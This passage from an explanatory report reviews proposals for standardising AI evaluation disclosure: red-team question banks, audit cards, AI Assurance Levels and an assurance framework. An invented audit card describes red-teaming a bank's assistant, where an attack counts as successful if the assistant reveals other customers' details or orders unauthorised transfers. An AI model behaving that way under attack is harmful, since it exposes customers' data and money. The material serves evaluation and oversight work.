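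The narrow guidance on benchmarks has made the most progress. NAAIMES took several of its principles from NIST AI 800-2 within six months of the draft's publication, though the United States belongs to the network and so was partly adopting its own guidance. Evaluators who run the same kind of test face the same practical questions, such as how to word a prompt or check an automated grader, so they can agree more easily than people debating red teaming, who often disagree about which work to do.

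The largest gap is in auditing. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, but none of these testing documents explains what such an audit should include.

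## Attempts to standardise what reports disclose

Committees may take years to agree on what "red teaming" means, and people have to interpret reports in the meantime. An alternative is to leave the terms without a standard definition and have every report state what the assessors did. Bogen recommended in 2025 that auditors and assessors disclose their methods, the assumptions that shaped their work and the version of the system they examined. Readers who have those details can interpret a result correctly whether the report is called an audit or an evaluation.

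AISI reports that the government testing institutes in NAAIMES agree in principle that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they start and state it in their reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), explains that knowing the purpose helps readers judge whether the evaluators chose suitable data, metrics and experiments.

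Researchers have proposed more detailed designs. Some list questions that a report should answer. Others summarise the answers as a level or grade, which is easier to read but can mislead in the same way as the word "audited".

### Questions for a red team

Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting red-teaming exercises, so they wrote a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after each exercise.

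| Stage | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model will the team attack, and with what safeguards? What is the threat model? Which weakness is the team looking for, why that one, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team, and what incentives do they have? |
| During | How much time and computing power does the team have, and would a real attacker have as much? What instructions, access, methods and automated tools does it have? |
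| After | What did the exercise use up in time, money and expertise? Did it succeed by the criteria set beforehand? Who may read the report, and why are any details missing? Who will reduce the risks, and how will anyone know whether that worked? |

The question about the threat model distinguishes three purposes that are all called "red teaming": illustrating a few weaknesses, finding as many kinds as possible, and measuring the risk of one in particular. If a team set out to illustrate a few weaknesses and reports five, readers can't infer that there are only five.

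Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name any significant risks that the team knew it had not investigated. Otherwise a hospital, for example, can't tell whether anyone looked for the harms that matter to its patients. None of the six exercises they studied had a published total cost, although publishing it would reveal little to an attacker. Outsiders need such figures to judge whether they could afford their own exercise.

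The question bank is mainly a guide to running a red-teaming exercise. A company could answer every question in an internal file and publish only that its system was "red teamed". Feffer and colleagues presented the bank as a starting point, to be improved with the people who would use it.

### Audit cards

A later proposal concentrates on the report itself. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up a checklist from 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing people who design, write or use evaluations. An audit card has six headings:

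- who the assessors are, including their expertise and background
- what they examined, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the organisers chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, who can see the results, and how to report a mistake

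Throughout the card, assessors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can add this information to an existing report instead of publishing a separate document. The details under "how" depend on the type of evaluation. In automated evaluations, for instance, a language model often marks the answers, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A reader would want to know which model marked them.

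Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by AI developers and outside assessors. Nearly all described what the assessors had tested and how, but far fewer described the assessors' circumstances.

| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Assessors' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 |
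| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 |
| Assessors' background | 3 |
| How the organisers chose assessors, conflicts of interest, or contracts | 3 |
| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that mentioned contracts or selection tended to describe the people hired to provide a human comparison, not the assessors. The scores measure only how fully a report described the work, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The sample is small and now fairly old, and three-point scores are crude, but the missing items are so basic that a finer scale would hardly change the conclusion.

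Some organisations could have disclosed more. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2, so the company could write a fuller report than it usually did. Interviewees suggested that evaluators sometimes leave out how the organisers chose them because they lack time, or because they think technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and AI companies' own policies. Most called for some kind of assessment, but only eight asked for disclosure of matters such as conflicts of interest. Only two asked for details of the assessors' access and resources, so evaluators could usually omit either kind of information without breaking a rule.

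A reporting standard can go into more detail if it covers only one kind of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, sets out how developers should report evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. It covers what the developers tested, how they tested it, and how the results inform decisions.

### An invented card for a bank's assistant

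Suppose the bank from the earlier example announces that "independent experts red teamed our assistant before launch". An audit card for that exercise might contain these entries.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Three security engineers who had tested chatbots before, but never a bank's systems |
| What | Version 2 of the assistant, in English, connected to a dummy payment system. The team did not test the login page or the telephone help desk |
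| How | 600 attempts, based on 40 ideas. An attempt succeeded if the assistant revealed another customer's details or ordered a transfer from another customer's account. Six ideas worked |
| Access and resources | Queries only, with safeguards switched on, for five working days |
| Integrity | The bank chose the firm without inviting other bids and paid a fixed fee. The firm also sells the bank its message filter |
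| Review and communication | A colleague outside the team checked the report. The bank received the full version and the public a one-page summary |
| Assumptions and limitations | The team assumed that attackers would type to the assistant, and did not try hiding instructions in emails |
| Out of date if | The bank changes the model or gives the assistant new tools |

The bank's announcement is true, but the card makes it much less reassuring. The "independent experts" work for a firm that was partly testing its own filter. They found six ways to make the assistant misbehave. They never tested the assistant with the real payment system, so they could have missed a fault in the connection between the two. If the bank launched version 3 with a different model, readers could tell from the last entry that the findings no longer applied.

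The card doesn't show whether the bank fixed the six weaknesses. Staufer and colleagues' checklist has no question about repairs, but Feffer and colleagues' question bank has several. A customer deciding whether to trust the assistant would probably care most about the repairs, so the bank should publish its answers to those questions too.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI developers to state how much confidence their findings deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on what the auditors can see and how much they check for themselves.

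| Level | Access | Evidence | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with its reasoning visible and safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditors' own tests, limited red teaming, and interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; past incidents | Repeats of some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, and checks that customers use the same model the auditors examined | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
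| AAL-3, high | Everything inside all models; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing, and reviews of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all relevant activity; short-notice inspections | Checks of the hardware itself, by several teams working independently | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

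An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, and its auditors might conclude that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 audit takes several months, and its auditors might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-3 audits last years, and AAL-4 audits are continuous. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations where even a determined attempt by the company to cheat must fail, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

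In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The levels are meant to guard against the "abstraction error" of judging a whole company by one part of it, which Brundage and colleagues say can happen in at least four ways. Auditors may examine a company's best-known product while a riskier model is running internally. They may test a product before the company adds a new tool or relaxes a filter. They may find each component safe on its own when the combination is dangerous. Or they may find the public product secure while the company stores the model itself so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run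 it without any safeguards.

Higher levels reduce these errors because auditors examine more of the company, but most of the errors remain possible at AAL-1. Although the system is designed to prevent abstraction errors, its labels can contribute to them. For example, a customer might hear that a developer "achieved AAL-1" and conclude from this that the whole company is safe.

### Assurance instead of audit

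Kim and colleagues built a third-party framework for all kinds of AI systems, not just the most advanced. They wanted organisations to volunteer early, so they avoided the word "audit" because of its punitive associations. They acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for much the same work.

The assessor first identifies the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, from the original idea to monitoring after release, and interviews them with a prepared set of questions. The assessor also collects data, code and documents. A scoring table then rates both the process and its results at each stage as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". The whole system receives one of four final grades:

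1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The lowest grade is useful because readers can see from it that a company showed its assessor very little. Otherwise, they would have to notice what is missing from the report.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The second was the public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the document tool's developers had not properly consulted the employees it was meant to help. One participant described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An employee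 who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people afterwards but had no way to find out.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the framework after a ten-minute presentation. They generally considered it comprehensive and easy to learn, though one said it suited general-purpose AI less well and another found it too high-level. The housing employee struggled with some of the questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all.

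These results show that the interviews can uncover real problems, but not that the full framework works. In the two trials, Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance records or documentation, so they tested how the framework examines process but not how it examines results. That is a serious gap, because covering both was one of their main reasons for preferring "assurance" to "audit". The researchers also ran the trials themselves, and the accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped to fund them. Kim and colleagues disclose this funding, as an audit card would require.

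Kim and colleagues use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include someone from another department of the same organisation, although ISO/IEC would call that a first-party assessment.

### Conditions that evaluators set for themselves

Evaluators can disclose more without waiting for a regulator or a standards committee. METR's policy is to reduce its conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Its 2026 reports also give details of access. Conflicts of interest and access are two of the subjects that Staufer and colleagues found most neglected. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed the founding of the AI Evaluator Forum as one of several promising signs that evaluators were becoming better organised.

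Developers have described their own practice in less binding terms. A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) outlines how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims or add expertise they lack. This leaves each developer to decide when to use one.

### Secrecy and cost

Developers can reasonably object that a full report might help criminals or competitors. Staufer and colleagues reply that assessors can redact sensitive passages and describe a team's background in aggregate, without identifying anyone. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. Feffer and colleagues would let organisers withhold details if they justify doing so.

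These replies are largely convincing, because the information most often missing from the 20 reports wasn't dangerous. A criminal gains little from learning who paid the assessors or that they had only five days. Non-disclosure agreements may still prevent assessors from publishing such facts. But Staufer and colleagues' checklist includes such contractual limits, and if a report mentions one, readers at least know that something may be missing.

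Cost is a bigger problem for the levels than for the cards. Assessors already know who hired them and how long they had, so writing it down should take little time, though Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough card could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. An AAL requires more investigation as well as more disclosure. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers could easily afford this. The price would be too high for a small company selling software to hospitals, but the levels are intended only for developers of the most advanced AI.

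Kim and colleagues suggest starting their own framework early to save money, because mistakes are cheaper to fix then and the people who made the decisions haven't yet left. Participants in their study also suggested replacing some interviews with emails and concentrating on high-risk systems.

### Empty answers and advertised levels

An assessor can complete a checklist without telling readers anything about the particular test. They could answer a question about limitations with "No test can find every flaw", which is true of any test. Staufer and colleagues' own figures suggest that this happens. Eighteen of the 20 reports mentioned limitations, but ten of those did so only minimally. OpenAI's report on its o1 model, for example, discussed limits on what the company had evaluated but not substantial weaknesses in the method.

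Answers can also be false, and a reader of the bank's card cannot check that the team made 600 attempts. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure is a first step towards this. They have a point, since it is easier to prove that someone lied about a specific number than about having "red teamed" a product. Someone still has to check the disclosures, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Kim and colleagues, who worry that companies will comply only for show, suggest studying whether regular publication of assurance reports would pressure them to improve.

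A level is even easier to misuse, because it fits in an advertisement. "AAL-2 assured" describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, but it sounds like a safety rating. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The Common Criteria levels have the same weakness, as the Windows 2000 certificate showed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports always state the scope, conclusions and reasoning along with the level, and that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Both rules would help people who read the report, but not people who see only the advertisement. Until an accrediting body exists, a company and its auditor can also claim a level without anyone else's approval.

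### New words for old confusion

Some of these proposals add to the confusion over terms. Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for any systematic evaluation of a model by an organisation, including a developer's own benchmark tests. A company could therefore publish an "audit card" for work that no accountant or certification body would call an audit. The card would show that the company had evaluated its own model, but readers who saw only the title would not know this.

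After writing most of their paper, Brundage and colleagues found that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that "AAL" also stands for "Authenticator Assurance Level" in a related field. They admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other professions. They still count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR called it a review.

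"Assurance" also has no settled meaning. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds another to those used by the accountants, Kim and colleagues, and the British government. It uses "AI assurance" for all independent work on whether AI is trustworthy and, unlike the British guidance, excludes vendors' checks of their own products. A buyer offered an "assurance report" would still need to ask who wrote it and what they did.

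The question bank avoids this problem because people can answer its questions without learning a new word. The cards nearly avoid it too, since they would work just as well under the title "About this evaluation". Levels and grades can't avoid it, because readers have to learn what each one means before they can use it.

### Use so far

There is little evidence yet of how these designs work in practice. Feffer and colleagues left testing the question bank to future research. Staufer and colleagues' 20 reports show what was missing before the cards were proposed, but not whether the cards improve reporting. Brundage and colleagues themselves classified the examples of AAL-1 audits, and several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more demand for audits.

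Incentives may matter more than the design. A lawyer at a large car company, interviewed by Kim and colleagues, could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams usually know the business and the system better. That objection is to outside assessors, and it does not justify leaving out what a company's own teams did. But a company whose card would look like the bank's has an obvious reason to publish only the announcement, unless a customer or a law requires the rest.
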